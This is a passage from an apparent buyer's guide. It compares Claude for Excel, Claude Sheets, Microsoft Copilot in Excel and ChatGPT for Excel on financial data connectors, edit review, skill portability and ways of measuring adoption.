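A company can run each template in two ways. As a plugin in Claude Cowork or Claude Code, it works alongside an analyst and can produce a model in Excel and slides in PowerPoint. As a Managed Agent, it runs on Anthropic's servers, for example every night, and logs each tool call for compliance staff to inspect. The managed version was still in public beta. It saves developers from building much of the infrastructure, but they still have to adapt the template to the firm's rules. Anthropic expects a person to approve the work before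 it goes to a client.

For the acquisition, the retailer could use the valuation reviewer as an extra check on its workbook, though not as an independent second opinion.

Anthropic released Claude Sheets, its own spreadsheet, in November, in beta on all paid plans. If a user asks for a hiring budget, for example, Claude creates the tabs, formulas and drop-down lists. Colleagues can then edit the sheet together, and Claude outlines each change it makes. *Claude now has its own workplace tools* (Simons, 2026) describes Sheets and the tools released with it as a challenge to Microsoft Office and Google Workspace.

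Sheets is moving in that direction, but it isn't yet a replacement for Excel. Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) describes Sheets' functions as simple for now and directs people who need more to Excel, either by exporting the file or by using the add-in. A hiring budget would be a good first use. The retailer's valuation should stay in Excel, where the checks and existing formulas are.

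### Microsoft's Copilot in Excel

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can also run on Claude. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude powers Agent Mode, the part of Copilot that builds and edits workbooks. A company that wants Claude's models in Excel therefore may not need Anthropic's add-in. The results may still differ, because each product gives the model its own instructions and tools. Yen and colleagues found that results differed even between Anthropic's add-in and its web app.

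Anthropic brought financial data into its Excel panel only shortly before Microsoft did. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) dates Copilot's LSEG and Moody's connectors to May, three months after Anthropic's. In June, Microsoft added the other four of the six providers on Anthropic's February list (Daloopa, FactSet, PitchBook and S&P Global), although FactSet was still in preview. It also added CB Insights and Morningstar.

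The providers have little reason to favour one assistant. By April, Moody's was working with Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Hawley's *Moody's Embeds Credit Intelligence in Microsoft 365 Copilot & Excel*. LSEG also lets customers use their licensed data in Copilot. A buyer should therefore choose the data and the assistant separately, and check that the data contract covers both. Microsoft, like Anthropic's partners, warns that the data may need a separate licence.

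Microsoft's strongest advantage is that Copilot can already draw context from a company's files and conversations, through a feature called Work IQ. Microsoft's *Use connected financial intelligence with Copilot in real financial workflows* gives the example of an analyst comparing the firm's own earnings estimates with other analysts' estimates from LSEG. Microsoft labels its examples as illustrations, so they don't show how well this works. Claude can reach company files and email through a Microsoft 365 connector, but someone has to set it up first.

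Copilot also has good tools for reviewing changes. Before it starts, it can ask questions and write a plan listing the ranges, formulas and assumptions it would change. Since agents often fail by misreading their instructions, reading such a plan could prevent many errors. An analyst can prompt Claude to do the same. Copilot's edits appear under its own name in Excel's Show Changes pane, next to colleagues' edits. Anthropic says on its product page that Claude highlights the cells it changes. The highlights are easy to see but can't replace a history of who changed what.

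### OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel

ChatGPT for Excel is closer to Anthropic's product, since it is also a third-party add-in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) announced the beta on 5 March, just over two weeks after Sonnet 4.6 was released. At first, the financial data integrations were available only in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI added support for app integrations to the Excel add-in on 22 April and made the add-in generally available on 5 May.

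| | Claude for Excel | Copilot in Excel | ChatGPT for Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Paid Claude plans | Microsoft 365 Copilot customers | All ChatGPT plans |
| Models | Claude | Include Claude | GPT |
| Outside data in Excel since | February 2026 | May 2026 for LSEG and Moody's | April 2026 |
| Control over edits | Warning before overwriting data | Optional plan and Show Changes | Permission before changes |
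| Related spreadsheet product | Claude Sheets, in beta | None needed, as Microsoft owns Excel | Add-in for Google Sheets |

OpenAI's add-in is the cheapest of the three to try, and it suits a company that uses both Excel and Google Sheets. Like Claude, it links its answers to cells. During the beta, OpenAI warned of slow responses, untidy formatting and trouble with complex formulas. It reported a score of 87.3% on investment banking tasks, but it used an internal benchmark, so the score doesn't show which add-in is better.

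### The spreadsheet's owner or an outside assistant

VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint* points out that Microsoft and Google can put AI directly into programs people already use. Outside companies such as Anthropic depend on those programs. Anthropic reported that after Microsoft 365 updates in September and October 2026, some Windows users of the Claude add-in couldn't find their chat history or uploaded skills, and said it was working with Microsoft on a fix. A company should keep the original files of any skill it relies on.

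The argument for an outside assistant is that it also works beyond Microsoft's programs. An analyst can use the same connectors and skills in Excel and the Claude app, and developers can use the same models through the API. The company can also choose among three large cloud providers. Anthropic's marketplace lists more than 9,000 connectors and plugins, including some made by users, though the retailer probably needs only a few.

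Switching may be easier than it looks because Copilot can load a skill from a SKILL.md file, a format that Anthropic's skills also use. The retailer could write its valuation rules once and try them in both products. Rules such as "never type a number over a formula" should work in both, but code written for one assistant's tools may not.

A company that already pays for Copilot should probably test it first, with a Claude model where possible. If Anthropic's add-in then saves enough extra time on the same workbooks, or offers a connector the company needs, a second subscription is easy to justify. A company without Copilot has less reason to start with it and should also test ChatGPT.

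### How many companies use it

Anthropic's announcements include little information about how widely companies use the add-in. ServiceNow, which makes software for running company operations, told Anthropic it was "rapidly" adopting Claude for Microsoft 365 but gave no number. The clearest figure is from a customer statement in the May finance announcement, according to which all of the roughly 400 employees at the hedge fund Walleye Capital use Claude Code. The figure doesn't show how many use Claude in Excel.

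Microsoft has a much larger potential audience. *Microsoft taps finance body to guide Copilot in Excel* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Excel has close to 750 million users. But many of them may never have opened Copilot.

The retailer can get a better measure of its own use than any of these figures. On an Enterprise plan, Anthropic's Analytics API shows activity by user, app and day. If 45 of 50 analysts open the add-in during the first month but only 15 use it every week, the retailer could truthfully report either 90% or 30% adoption. The 30% figure is the better guide to how many subscriptions to renew.
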